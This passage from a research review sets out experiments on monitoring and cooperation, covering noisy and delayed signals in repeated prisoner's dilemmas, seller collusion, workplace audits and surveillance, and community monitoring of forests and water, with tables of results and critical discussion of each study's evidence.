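Designers of software agents and robots must also decide how much their agents should observe. *Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information* (2014) simulated agents that search for treasure and can learn from one another's actions. Agents that never observed the others found treasure 0.18 times per turn on average. This rate peaked at about 0.32 when agents had a 30% chance of observing each of the others' actions. At higher chances, what they learned from other agents seemed to drown out what they learned from their surroundings.

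Here the group performs best with an intermediate amount of observation, but the agents have no reason to cheat one another. The result suggests that too much observation can make a group worse at a shared task, but it doesn't show that more observation makes anyone less cooperative.

*Optimal Network Topology for Effective Collective Response* (2018) describes a different tradeoff in a swarm of 11 physical robots that tried to follow a rotating leader. More connections between the robots helped when the leader turned slowly but hindered them when it turned fast, because a tightly connected group is slow to change course. The researchers varied how many neighbours each robot could sense, not how often it sensed them. The swarm was too small to reveal a best number of neighbours between the minimum and the maximum.

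### Do people pay for information?

If information is expensive, people may buy too little of it to enforce cooperation. In *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?*, Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2019) tested this with 240 participants in groups of four. In each of 20 periods, members could contribute up to 20 points to a common pot, and every point contributed paid 0.4 points to each member. They then saw reports of one another's contributions and could pay to punish each other. The reports were accurate 50% of the time by default, 75% if a member bought one unit of extra accuracy, and 100% if the member bought two. A unit cost 0.2 points in some groups and 1 point in others. In half the groups, members learned who had bought information before they decided how much to contribute.

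| Price and visibility of purchases | Average units bought, out of 2 | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, visible | 1.18 | 15.3 |
| Cheap, hidden | 1.04 | 14.7 |
| Expensive, hidden | 0.62 | 12.7 |
| Expensive, visible | 0.47 | 9.4 |

People bought less information at the higher price, and almost always bought either full accuracy or none. If they had only wanted to deter free riders as cheaply as possible, many should have bought a single unit, because the first unit saves more on punishment than the second. Buying all or nothing makes more sense for people who want to avoid punishing the wrong person. Those who bought no information mostly did not punish anyone.

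The higher price of information cut contributions sharply when purchases were visible, but had no clear effect when they were hidden. In the visible groups, members contributed about 1.4 points more for each extra unit that the others bought on average, apparently because they took the purchase as a warning. By the same reasoning, members who can see that nobody is buying information have little to fear. But members chose how much to buy, so some of the association between purchases and contributions may reflect differences between groups.

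These results only partly support the view that occasional checks are enough. Groups with cheap information bought little more than half of what was available and still contributed about three-quarters of the maximum. But groups with expensive information and visible purchases bought only about a quarter of what was available, and their contributions fell below half of the maximum.

### When the partner can see the check

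*Should transparency be (in-)transparent?* (Drouvelis, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse, 2021) studied visibility more directly. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for 15 rounds, with one player moving first. The second player could look at the first player's choice before making her own, apparently for free. Both players saw the outcome at the end of each round. In some pairs, the first player also learned whether the second had looked.

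Players cooperated 72% of the time when checks were visible and 58% when they were hidden, the opposite of what we would expect if people resented being checked. A simple comparison of the pairs leaves some doubt about this difference (p = 0.056), though a regression that uses every round gives stronger evidence. Second players checked about 80% of the time whether or not the checks were visible, so they did not seem to worry about causing offence.

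Drouvelis and colleagues suggest that looking reveals what kind of partner one has. Someone who will return cooperation needs this information, but someone who intends to defect regardless has no use for it. Second players who later said they would match their partner's choice had looked 88% of the time, compared with 71% for the others, although this difference is also uncertain.

Their explanation does not account for everything. In some pairs, a computer decided at random whether the second player saw the first player's choice, so her seeing it revealed nothing about her. Visibility was still associated with at least as large a difference in cooperation (69% against 50%), though with only 34 participants in each condition, that gap could be due to chance. Visibility may help partly because the first player can tell whether the second player defected in response to his move or without seeing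 it.

The result still counts against a strong version of the displacement view, at least for partners who meet repeatedly and can benefit from each other's checks. It does not show how few checks are enough, because the rate at which second players looked was high and about the same in every condition.

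## Do people cooperate less when noisy information comes fast?

The case against frequent, noisy reports rests on calculations of the best payoff players could sustain, but real players may behave differently. The few laboratory tests of this argument give it little support. One found that reporting at a middle pace had a modest advantage when players could talk beforehand. Another found that people cooperated less when noisy reports were held back.

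### Fast reactions with accurate information

When players see each other's choices accurately, they cooperate more if they can react faster, both in theory and in practice. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, paired students for prisoner's dilemmas that lasted 60 seconds each. Mutual cooperation paid each player 10 points. Depending on the version, mutual defection paid 4 or 8, and a lone defector got 14 or 18 while the partner got nothing. Some students could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw the other's switches almost instantly. Others played eight rounds in the minute or made a single choice. The median rate of mutual cooperation was 89% in continuous play, 25% with eight rounds and zero with a single choice.

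Players gained little by defecting in continuous play because their partners responded in a median of 0.62 seconds, about a hundredth of the game. Earning 18 instead of 10 for that long raised a player's average for the game by 0.08 points, whereas doing so for one round out of eight would raise it by a full point. Players risked just as little by offering to cooperate. The computer chose the starting moves at random, and 95% of the pairs that did not start in mutual cooperation eventually reached it, typically within three seconds.

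Everyone knew when the minute would end, so standard theory predicts defection throughout. Friedman and Oprea explain the cooperation by assuming that players tolerate very small losses. With some further assumptions, they predict a median cooperation rate of

1 − √2 × xτ/(10 − y),

where x is the lone defector's payoff, y is the payoff from mutual defection and τ is the reaction time as a share of the game. For x = 18 and y = 4, this gives 93% with 60 rounds a minute, 47% with eight and zero with four. In new sessions with between two and 60 rounds, cooperation never took hold with two or four rounds, then rose almost in a straight line as reaction times shrank.

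These results support the deterrence view for accurate information. They don't show how much of the effect came from faster reports and how much from faster responses, because shorter rounds brought both. The effect may also be weaker in groups. *Continuous time and communication in a public-goods experiment* (Oprea, Charness and Friedman, 2014) found that continuous play raised cooperation less when people contributed to a common pot than it had in the prisoner's dilemma. When group members could also chat, the median participant contributed everything.

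### Two sellers and a noisy price

In theory, fast play reduces cooperation only when information is noisy. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion*, tested whether noise makes collusion most common at a middle pace. Two sellers each choose to produce 3 or 4 units. If both produce 3, each earns 2 points a period on average, and if both produce 4, they earn nothing. If one produces 4 and the other 3, the first earns 4 points and the second loses 1.

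The sellers saw only the market price, never each other's output. Cheating by one seller lowered the average price from 6 to 5, but random shocks with a standard deviation of 1.3 easily hid the drop. Depending on the version, sellers could change their output every period, every two periods or every three. Games lasted 10 to 11.5 periods on average in all versions.

According to the theory, collusion can be an equilibrium only in the two-period version, because faster decisions cause too many mistaken price wars and slower ones leave a cheat unpunished for too long.

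| Sellers could change output | Cooperation without chat | Cooperation with chat | Initial cooperation with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every period | 28% | 70% | 2.9 periods |
| Every two periods | 24% | 74% | 5.9 periods |
| Every three periods | 23% | 66% | 3.1 periods |

Without chat, none of the differences between versions was significant. This is consistent with the theory, because overproduction by both sellers is an equilibrium in every version, and most pairs drifted towards it. Bigoni and colleagues therefore ran new sessions in which each pair could exchange text messages for two minutes before a game.

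Chat roughly tripled cooperation, even in the two versions where the theory rules out collusion. Average cooperation rates still did not differ significantly across versions in a simple comparison, but pairs in the two-period version went significantly longer before the first defection than pairs in the one-period version (p = 0.016) or the three-period version (p = 0.025).

By chance, games in the two-period version also ran longer, which complicates both measures. Longer games had lower average cooperation but left room for a longer initial spell of cooperation. After a correction for length, average cooperation was significantly lower than in the two-period version in both other versions, by 11 percentage points in the one-period version and 13 in the three-period version. After the same correction, initial spells in the one-period version no longer differ significantly from those in the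 two-period version, and those in the three-period version differ only at the 10% level. The correction therefore strengthens the evidence for an inverted U in average cooperation but weakens it for initial spells.

A clear result would have been surprising, because the incentives hardly differed between versions. With these payoffs, the threat of a permanent price war can sustain collusion only if b − 2q is at least (1 − δ)/δ. Here q is the chance that a price war starts after a block in which both sellers held back, b is the chance if one of them cheated, and δ is the chance that the game continues. The best choice of cutoff price gives these values:

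| Sellers could change output | Highest possible b − 2q | Required b − 2q |
|---|---|---|
| Every period | 0.104 | 0.111 |
| Every two periods | 0.225 | 0.220 |
| Every three periods | 0.323 | 0.351 |

Collusion is only just possible in the two-period version and only just impossible in the one-period version. Participants could hardly have noticed such a small difference. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that future experiments should use versions that differ more.

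The chats are better evidence that people recognise the problem of false alarms. Messages about being patient after a low price appeared in 18.5% of chats when sellers could change output every period, 9.5% when they could change it every two periods and 4.8% when they could change it every three. One participant wrote, "if you get a loss its the shock not me". Threats were also about twice as common in the one-period version as in the others. In the two faster versions, pairs that discussed patience cooperated for longer at the start, but pairs already inclined to cooperate may have been more likely to discuss it.

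Bigoni and colleagues varied how often sellers could act. In every version, each period produced one price. Sellers saw the prices only at the end of each block, but they could not have acted on them earlier. The experiment therefore does not show how delaying reports affects people who can still act in the meantime.

### Holding the reports back

Evdokimov and Rahman varied how long they delayed the shared signal, while letting players change their choices at any time. In theory, a delay of 100 rounds, or 15 seconds, should have raised the best attainable payoff from 10 points per player to more than 14.5.

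Delaying the noisy information lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points (standard error 3.6) in an experiment with 248 students at the University of Minnesota. It also lowered average payoffs by about 1.3 points a round, from a base of 9.9. In an earlier pilot, 66 participants watched their own noisy earnings instead of a shared signal, and payoffs were again lower under delay.

Much of the effect appeared in the players' opening choices. Delay reduced the time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation by 8.9 percentage points, but among pairs that opened the same way, the estimated reduction was only 4.4 points and no longer statistically significant. Delay therefore seems to have discouraged people from starting to cooperate, before any signals from that game could have misled them. Delay had no clear effect in the practice games, so participants may have learned there that cooperation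 was hard to establish without prompt feedback.

The theory's prediction is less certain than it looks, because people cannot react within a round of 0.15 seconds. Friedman and Oprea's players took 0.62 seconds to respond, which is about four such rounds. If players in effect keep each choice for four rounds, they already have four signals about it, and the best attainable payoff is about 14.7 points even with immediate reports. Delaying the reports could then raise the payoff very little, so the theory would predict little difference between the two versions. It still would not predict the loss that Evdokimov and Rahman found.

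The slow version, with one second per round, gave players time to respond to every signal, so the theoretical maximum of 10 points applies. Cooperation was 2.6 percentage points lower than in the fast version with immediate reports. That difference is not significant, but with a standard error of 3.9 points, a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Participants in the slow version also played only about two games each, versus about nine in the fast version. The experiment did not include a slow game with delayed reports, which would have shown how delay affects players who can otherwise respond to each signal.

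Delay does not always reduce cooperation. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, describe an earlier experiment by Cason and Khan in which some groups saw their members' contributions accurately but late. These groups did not contribute significantly more or less than groups that saw contributions immediately.

Evdokimov and Rahman submitted their paper to a conference in Paris in 2015, but it does not seem to have appeared in a journal. A single unpublished experiment, even with a supporting pilot, is weak evidence that delay generally harms cooperation, but it is stronger evidence against the claim that delay brings people the large gains that are possible in theory.

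### How people treat a bad signal

People may avoid much of the harm the theory predicts from fast reports by being lenient, which means not punishing after a single bad signal. A related habit is forgiveness, which means cooperating again after punishing for a while.

Aoyagi and Fréchette studied how people respond as signals become less accurate. Their 240 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 90% chance of another round each time, and most of them saw only a shared number that tended to be higher when players cooperated. On a scale where constant mutual defection scores 0 and constant mutual cooperation scores 100, the payoffs were:

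| Noise in the signal | Best payoff in theory | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 85 |
| Low | 95 | 77 |
| Medium | 49 | 70 |
| High | 0 | 47 |
| No signal at all | 0 | 27 |

Payoffs fell steadily as noise increased, which supports the deterrence view that accurate monitoring helps. But players with medium or high noise earned more than the theory allows. Under high noise, this may be because some people cooperate with anybody, since participants who changed partners every round had a similar score, 42. That explanation is less convincing for the score of 70 under medium noise.

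The participants mostly looked at the latest signal and cooperated if it was above some threshold. Aoyagi and colleagues report in their own later experiment that this threshold fell as noise increased. When people knew that the signal was unreliable, it had to be worse before they punished.

That later experiment involved 206 participants at New York University. Each noisy signal about a player's choice was correct 90% of the time. In the last four games of each session, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with accurate information, 58% with noisy public signals and 46% with noisy private ones. The difference between accurate and noisy public information is significant, and it is evidence against the claim that greater accuracy never reduces cooperation.

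Accuracy may not fully explain that gap. With public signals, players also saw what their partner had seen about them, so a player who had cooperated could recognise when her partner was looking at a false alarm. Results from other experiments also differ on the effect of a little noise. Aoyagi and colleagues report that Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) also found that it increased cooperation, whereas Aoyagi and Fréchette had found that it reduced cooperation. In Evans and Sesmero (2022), *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, random variation in players' earnings reduced cooperation.

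Findings on leniency are more consistent. After cooperating and seeing a bad signal, participants in the New York experiment cooperated again 41% of the time when the information was accurate, 47% when it was noisy and private, and 55% when it was noisy and public. Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that lenient strategies made up a third of all strategies when information was accurate and about half with either kind of noise, though these estimates are imprecise.

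Leniency helps a great deal in that game. A player who punishes after one bad signal will wrongly punish a cooperative partner 10% of the time, but the chance of two false bad signals in a row is only 1%. If two players cooperated until either received a bad signal and then defected for good, a false alarm would end their cooperation with a probability of 19% in each round, and they would keep only about 37% of the possible gain from cooperating.

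The harm from a false alarm also depends on how severe the available punishment is. Ambrus and Greiner (2012) let members of groups contributing to a common pot punish one another under noisy monitoring, and varied how severe the punishment could be. Payoffs were lowest when the available punishment was moderately severe. Their experiment did not vary timing, but it suggests that the difference between fast and slow reports could depend on the severity of punishment.

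### Why behaviour departs from the theory

In theory, self-interested players cannot ignore early reports, because each would exploit the other's patience, but people in these experiments were patient anyway. Part of the reason may be that some participants cooperate whatever they see, so a lenient player who meets one of them loses nothing by overlooking a bad signal. Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that these unconditional cooperators made up about a fifth of participants under noisy public monitoring.

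In Evdokimov and Rahman's experiment, players with immediate reports seem to have judged a run of signals instead of each one. Cooperation started high in each 15-second block, declined as the block went on, and recovered when the next one began. Evdokimov and Rahman suggest that players cooperated until the signal had drifted too far below what they expected, then defected for the rest of the block. If so, players were already delaying judgement, so an imposed delay would help them less. The same pattern could also arise if players saw a good start to the block and felt safe to defect.

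Leniency can explain why quick reports did little damage, but not why delay reduced cooperation. Evdokimov and Rahman suggest that delay made it harder for players to learn what kind of partner they had. For example, a player who tries cooperating with someone who always defects loses 2 points a round. If signals arrive immediately, she can recognise such a partner about nine times out of ten after 30 rounds, or 4.5 seconds, when she has lost 60 points. If reports are delayed, she has to wait for the full 100 rounds and loses 200 points.

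Starting to cooperate was especially hard in this game because the signal improved only if both players cooperated at once. If one player cooperated while the other defected, the signal did not improve, so the other player could not see the attempt. In Friedman and Oprea's game, the other player saw it immediately and usually cooperated in return.

Uncertainty about the partner may not be the whole problem, because talking should largely remove that uncertainty but only partly helped. Some of Evdokimov and Rahman's participants could tell each other how often they planned to cooperate and how they would respond to the signal. These messages raised cooperation by about 11 percentage points, but average payoffs were significantly above 10 only when reports were immediate, and stayed at about 10 when they were delayed. The messages contained only a few numbers, though, and may have created less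 trust than the free chat that tripled cooperation among Bigoni and colleagues' sellers.

One conversation may also not be enough to sustain cooperation. Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, let some participants chat only before a game and others before every round. With noisy signals, a single chat produced high cooperation that then declined, while repeated chat kept it high. With accurate information, the extra chats helped much less. Chat made people more lenient and forgiving, and when signals were private, many participants truthfully told their partners what they had seen.

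Repeated chat therefore partly substituted for better monitoring. When a pair can discuss a bad signal, they have less reason to punish each other for it, so frequent signals are less likely to harm cooperation. The theoretical warning probably applies best to parties who cannot talk and who react automatically to each report, but none of these experiments tested such parties directly.

### A cleaner test of delay

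Bigoni and colleagues propose an experiment that fixes how often players can act and varies only how often information arrives. The differences in incentives should be large, and the rounds slow enough for people to respond to each report. The numerical game can meet both requirements. Suppose each round has a 95% chance of being followed by another, and a shared signal is bad 30% of the time if both players cooperate and 60% of the time otherwise. The best equilibrium payoff is 10 points each if reports arrive every round, and about 13.2 if they arrive in batches of three. A game would last 20 rounds on average, so even at ten seconds per round, participants could play more than a dozen games in an hour.

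Half of the pairs should be able to chat before each round, to separate coordination problems from incentive problems. Some pairs should receive accurate reports, which in theory should work equally well with or without batches of three. If batching helped only pairs that had noisy reports and could chat, the theory would be right about incentives, and coordination problems would explain the earlier failures. If batching still reduced cooperation among those pairs, uncertainty about a partner's plans would be a much less plausible explanation, and the theory would be a poor guide to behavior.

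Bigoni and colleagues also suggest varying the kind of signal to test the prediction that frequent decisions harm cooperation more with good news, such as sales, than with bad news. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) study another feature of noise, using repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the noisy public signals are correlated.

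## Does closer monitoring raise or lower effort in workplaces and commons?

In the experiments on noisy signals, people cooperated by pressing a key. Employees cooperate by working hard, and villagers who share a forest cooperate by taking less wood than they could. Monitors often see only part of what they do. Several experimenters have varied real checks on such behaviour, so we can ask when deterrence outweighs the loss of goodwill.

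### Watching someone you know

Dickinson and Villeval (2008), in *Does monitoring decrease work effort?*, tested Frey's prediction that the discipline monitoring imposes outweighs the goodwill it loses between strangers, but not between people who know each other. Their earlier working paper (Dickinson and Villeval, 2004) describes the experiment in detail. They paired 182 students in Lyon, one in each pair as principal and the other as agent. In each of 20 rounds, the agent had a minute to climb a hidden curve on a screen by clicking. Ordinary steps were free but too slow to reach the target height of 75. Fast steps cost points, and an agent needed to spend about 20 points on average to reach the target.

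The principal chose the probability of an audit, in steps of ten percentage points. Rates up to 20% were free, while a rate of 50% cost her 15 points and a rate of 100% cost 84. The agent earned 100 points unless an audit found that he had fallen short of the target, in which case he earned 60, or 20 if he had not reached a height of 40. A selfish agent would therefore aim for the target only if the expected penalty for missing it, 40 points times the audit rate, was at least 20 points, which requires an audit rate of at least 50%. At lower rates he would stop at 40, which cost him nothing, and with no audits he would not bother at all.

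For half of the rounds, the students changed partners every time and stayed anonymous. For the other half they kept the same partner, after five minutes of talking about their families, hobbies and favourite music. In some sessions the principal earned more when the agent climbed higher, and in others she received a fixed fee. The estimated change in output for every ten-point rise in the audit rate was:

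| | Changing, anonymous partners | Same partner, after an introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Principal profits from the agent's output | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Principal receives a fixed fee | +1.2 | +1.6 |

Agents worked harder under closer monitoring in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where the agent knew the principal and she profited from his work, monitoring had no net effect because lost goodwill reduced effort as much as discipline raised it. Without audits, these agents produced about 4 points more than anonymous agents. On these estimates, the two groups produce the same amount at an audit rate of about 40%, and the anonymous agents produce more above that rate.

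The published abstract reports some evidence that monitoring above a threshold reduces effort, but that evidence is thin. Average output in the personal pairs dropped at high audit rates and recovered when an audit was almost certain, but the gap between personal and anonymous pairs above the 50% rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The 2004 paper found no systematic evidence of crowding-out.

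Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because principals chose the audit rates themselves. They audited more after a bad round, by about two percentage points for every 10 points of missing output. When partners stay together, a lazy agent attracts more audits and goes on producing little, so heavy auditing and low output will coincide even if audits discourage nobody. This probably doesn't fully explain the link, since principals on a fixed fee reacted almost as strongly to bad rounds, yet their agents still produced more when audited more. Agents seem to have objected to close checks mainly when the principal stood to gain from them.

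Some agents showed goodwill that auditing could have eroded. About a quarter reached the target when they knew there would be no audit, and nearly a third did when the audit rate was between 10% and 30%. Principals rarely relied on this goodwill, and left the agent unaudited in only 53 of 1,820 rounds. In the personal pairs, principals who did not audit earned 92.6 points on average, against 68.0 for those who audited more than half the time. But audit rates above 50% cost at least 24 points, which accounts for the whole gap.

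Outside the laboratory, Dickinson and Villeval cite surveys of managers by Barkema and by Frey. Managers whose chief executive monitored them more closely worked shorter hours, while those whose parent company monitored them more closely, and impersonally, worked longer hours. These results fit Frey's theory, but hours are a crude measure of effort, and chief executives may most closely watch the managers who already work least.

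### Call centres, a car plant and online work

The call-centre experiment in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) avoids that problem because the experimenters varied the monitoring. When checks became rarer, a significant fraction of employees cheated more, while many others did not react. If the checks had been suppressing a lot of goodwill, some employees might have behaved better once the checks eased, but the experimenters did not find this. The checks may still have done lasting damage before the experiment began, in which case easing them would not bring the goodwill back.

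*Money or Monitoring* (Cai, Luo and Wang, 2025) describes an experiment that increased monitoring at a Chinese electric car maker. Workers are grouped into stations of two or three people, and managers, engineers and other staff already visited each station about 11 times a week, for roughly five minutes each time. The experimenters added one weekly visit to randomly chosen stations for six weeks. During this visit, the visitor stood at the station and filled in a form rating every worker. The stations with the extra visit had 116 workers, and the comparison stations had 200.

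Managers' ratings of the monitored workers rose by 3.1 points, from about 81 out of 100. Bonuses net of fines, which depend on records kept by other staff, rose by 23 yuan a month, or a few dollars. Quality and safety improved, but output and hours worked did not change significantly. This is a respectable gain, given that the number of visits rose by less than a tenth.

But the monitored workers were also about 12% less likely to still be at the firm at the end of the year, and the gap opened within about a week of the first extra visits. Replacing workers was so expensive that the costs of the extra monitoring exceeded its benefits. The programme would have looked like a success if only the performance of workers who stayed had been measured.

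It is less clear that deterrence produced the better ratings. The visitors pointed out mistakes, so new workers may have learned faster. The managers who gave the ratings also recorded the visits to each station, so they could have known who was getting extra attention. But bonuses rose too, and the managers did not award those, so biased ratings alone are unlikely to explain the result. Cai and colleagues found little sign that the workers who quit were better or worse than those who stayed.

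The same difficulty arises in an American study that found a larger effect. Jackson and Schneider's *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships* examined an auto-repair firm that gave its mechanics detailed checklists and monitored whether they used them. Revenue was 20% higher. A checklist reminds a mechanic to look at the brakes whether or not anyone checks the list afterwards, so monitoring may explain only part of the difference.

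Most monitoring at work is now electronic, and it seems to do little for performance on average. An early version of *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, pooled the results of many studies and found no gain in performance from monitoring that had no explicit purpose. Workers had better attitudes when the monitoring was transparent and less invasive. The newspaper site Mwanaspoti reports in *Staff monitoring* that the analysis covers more than 23,000 participants. According to that report, it found no evidence that monitoring improves work, and it found more stress however transparent the monitoring was.

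An average near zero could mean that electronic monitoring does nothing, or that it helps in some jobs and hurts in others. One difference may be whether employers explain their decisions about monitoring. In an experiment reported in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) randomly introduced or removed surveillance of online workers, and randomly gave or withheld a justification based on the workers' earlier productivity. Surveillance had no significant average effect. Leaving the decision unexplained lowered output, even when the decision was to stop the surveillance. Some of the harm that people attribute to monitoring may therefore come from arbitrary treatment.

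### When effort moves out of sight

Even a worker with no feelings about monitoring may neglect whatever the monitor cannot see. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the theory in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Take a technician who makes repairs, which her manager counts, and gives advice to colleagues, which nobody counts. Let x be her effort on repairs and y her effort on advice. She values each unit of either at 6 points, the manager adds a reward of w for each unit of repairs, and the effort costs her

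(x² + y²)/2 + kxy.

The number k, between 0 and 1, measures how far work on one task makes the other more tiring. She does best when

x + ky = 6 + w and y + kx = 6.

The second equation gives y = 6 − kx, so each extra unit of repairs reduces advice by k units. With k = 0.5 and no reward, she puts 4 units into each. A reward of 3 raises repairs to 8 and cuts advice to 2. Her total effort rises, but the firm gains only if the four extra units of repairs are worth more to it than the two lost units of advice. If the two tasks do not compete (k = 0), the reward does not change advice.

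Lost goodwill would instead reduce effort on both tasks. Suppose the reward is negligible, but the technician resents being counted and now values each unit at 5 instead of 6. Both repairs and advice fall from 4 units to about 3.3. Weak incentives should therefore shift very little effort if competition between tasks is the only problem, but they could still greatly reduce effort on both tasks if the problem is resentment.

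*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (Belot and Schröder, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) used this difference to tell the two apart in a field experiment. Belot and Schröder paid 91 students in Magdeburg €20 to identify the country of origin of 780 euro coins at home. The students chose a time the next day to return the coins. Some students' work was not checked. For the others, the employers checked one of the four boxes of coins and deducted either €1 for more than ten mistakes or €15 for more than two.

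| | No checks | Checks, €1 penalty | Checks, €15 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Students with at most two mistakes | 37% | 40% | 35% |
| Average lateness, in minutes | 0.8 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Students who stole coins | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reported working time, in minutes | 112 | 113 | 124 |

Checks made students about 35 percentage points more likely to come back late, and the size of the penalty barely changed the effect. If greater care over the coins had caused the delays, lateness should have risen mainly under the €15 penalty. The effect also remained when Belot and Schröder took account of mistakes and reported working time. They conclude that the students were retaliating for being distrusted, in the way that hurt them least. Students who worked badly risked losing pay, and stealing would presumably have made them feel guiltier than being late.

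Monitored students received part of their pay later, but that does not seem to be why they were late more often. Those facing the €1 penalty collected €19 when they returned the coins, almost as much as the unmonitored students, yet they were late as often as the other monitored students.

The evidence that the large penalty reduced mistakes is weaker than Belot and Schröder's highly significant result suggests, because their statistical model assumes much less variation between people than there was. The standard deviation was 16 mistakes in the group without checks and 11 in the group with the €15 penalty. A plain comparison of the averages gives a difference of 3.3 mistakes with a standard error of about 3.6, which is well within the range of chance. The large penalty also did not increase the share of students who met its standard of two mistakes. With about 30 students in each group,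 the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement.

A larger experiment isolates the loss of goodwill by using a control that workers could evade. In *Adverse effects of control?*, Herz and Zihlmann (2025) paid online workers a dollar to extract information from 20 pictures of lacrosse matches. Workers could skip a picture by marking it as unreadable. After a first batch without control, some workers were told that a computer would check the second batch and that they would lose their pay if they skipped more than eight pictures. They could still avoid the work by typing in nonsense.

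Control lowered the number of pictures that workers handled correctly by 5.5%. Those who had spent the most time on the first batch, and so seemed the most motivated, produced 8.7% less, while the others did not produce less. The loss also grew with difficulty:

| Difficulty of the pictures | Change in correct work under control |
|---|---|
| Easiest third | No significant change |
| Middle third | −8.3% |
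| Hardest third | −20.5% |

The rule treated all pictures alike, so a worker who had lost interest could save the most effort by giving up on the hard ones. A firm that earns most of its money from hard tasks would therefore lose more than the average of 5.5%. Resentment may not explain the whole loss. Only two of the 20 pictures were truly unreadable, so a limit of eight may have led conscientious workers to think the employer expected a lot of skipping.

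The level of monitoring at which goodwill disappears differs between these two experiments and the Lyon experiment. In Magdeburg, the mildest check reduced punctuality as much as the stricter regime did. In Lyon, agents who knew the principal seemed to tolerate light auditing and to object, if at all, only when audits became frequent. Light monitoring is therefore the worst choice in Magdeburg but may be the best in Lyon, possibly because the Lyon agents expected audits, which were announced in the rules of the game and used by almost every principal.

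### Forests, water and common pots

Users of a shared resource have no employer, and an outsider who wants to protect it often has few inspectors. Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis studied this situation in three Colombian villages in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (2000). Villagers played a game where they chose how much time to spend gathering firewood from a forest, knowing that heavier use would spoil the local water. Without any rule, they spent less time gathering than selfish players would, but more than was best for the group.

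Some groups then faced an outside limit on gathering firewood, backed by a fine and occasional inspections. In theory, even this weak enforcement should have led selfish players to gather less and left everyone better off. In practice, the villagers' choices moved towards pure self-interest, and the rule did little good. Groups that had no outside rule but could talk to one another did better. The rule, the fine and the inspections were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show which of them changed people's attitude, but it does show that occasional checks can fail when they replace restraint that people were already exercising.

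Monitoring by the users themselves has a better record. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (2021) reports coordinated trials by Tara Slough and colleagues in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. The researchers helped 400 communities start monitoring their own forests or water, and compared them with 347 others. Most of the 400 monitored regularly over the following year. Resource use fell modestly, and people became somewhat better informed and more satisfied.

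Outsiders started the monitoring in all six countries, so the studies don't establish that people accept checks by neighbours and resent checks by outsiders. The programmes also included meetings, training and sharing of results, any of which might have encouraged restraint without the monitoring. And a modest average effect over a year in real communities is hard to compare with choices in a game that lasts an afternoon.

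*How to Organize Monitoring and Punishment* (Goeschl, Haberl and Soldà, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which 932 online participants played five rounds in groups of four. Each member received 10 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, where every token paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Members also had a deposit of 6 tokens, which they could lose if they contributed fewer than 8 tokens and the monitoring detected it. The monitoring succeeded two times out of three.

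Goeschl and colleagues compared groups in which every member had to pay one token a round for monitoring with groups in which each member decided whether to pay. They combined both arrangements with three kinds of punishment: low contributors could give up their own deposit, members who had seen the contributions could each take away 2 tokens, or an automatic system could take all 6.

Monitoring did not raise contributions when low contributors could only punish themselves, even though other members could see what they had done. Monitoring with peer punishment raised contributions but not net earnings. Monitoring with automatic punishment raised contributions by more, and it also raised net earnings. Whether monitoring was compulsory or voluntary mattered much less, though net earnings were higher when it was voluntary because fewer members paid for it.

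The automatic penalty was too small by itself to stop a selfish player from free riding. Contributing 8 tokens costs a player 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 tokens, after counting the share that comes back, while the expected penalty for contributing nothing is at most 6 × 2/3 = 4. Contributions still rose, perhaps because players disliked losing the deposit more than its expected value would imply, or because they were willing to contribute once they trusted that free riders would be penalized. Either way, this penalty, unlike the fine in the Colombian villages, does not seem to have worked against people's willingness to cooperate.

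### What decides whether effort rises

The studies differ in who does the monitoring, whether it has consequences, how well the people know each other, and how much of the valuable work can be monitored.

| Study | Who checks | What follows | What the checks cover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickinson and Villeval, anonymous pairs | A changing partner | A large pay cut | All the output | More effort |
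| Dickinson and Villeval, personal pairs, principal profits | A familiar partner | A large pay cut | All the output | No change on average |
| Cai and colleagues | Plant staff | Small bonuses and fines | Much of the work | Better ratings, more resignations |
| Belot and Schröder, €1 penalty | The employer | Almost nothing | Accuracy only | Same accuracy, more lateness |
| Belot and Schröder, €15 penalty | The employer | A large pay cut | Accuracy only | Perhaps better accuracy, more lateness |
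| Herz and Zihlmann | A computer | Loss of all pay | Skipping only | Less correct work |
| Goeschl and colleagues, self-punishment | The group or a central system | Nothing, unless the offender chooses it | Contributions, two times in three | No change |
| Goeschl and colleagues, automatic penalty | The group or a central system | Loss of the deposit | Contributions, two times in three | Higher contributions |
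| Cardenas and colleagues | An outside inspector | A fine, rarely | Firewood gathering | Little gain |
| Slough and colleagues | The community | Varied by community | Use of the resource | Slightly less use |

A credible consequence is the best-supported condition for monitoring to raise effort in whatever the monitor can check. Goeschl and colleagues varied the consequence at random and found that monitoring had no effect without one. *Pay for Locally Monitored Performance*, a trial in Ugandan primary schools, found a similar pattern in a real job. Teachers' attendance did not improve when head teachers only reported on it, but it did when the reports were linked to bonus pay. The Indian nurses described at the start of the report stopped responding to time clocks when administrators began to excuse their absences.

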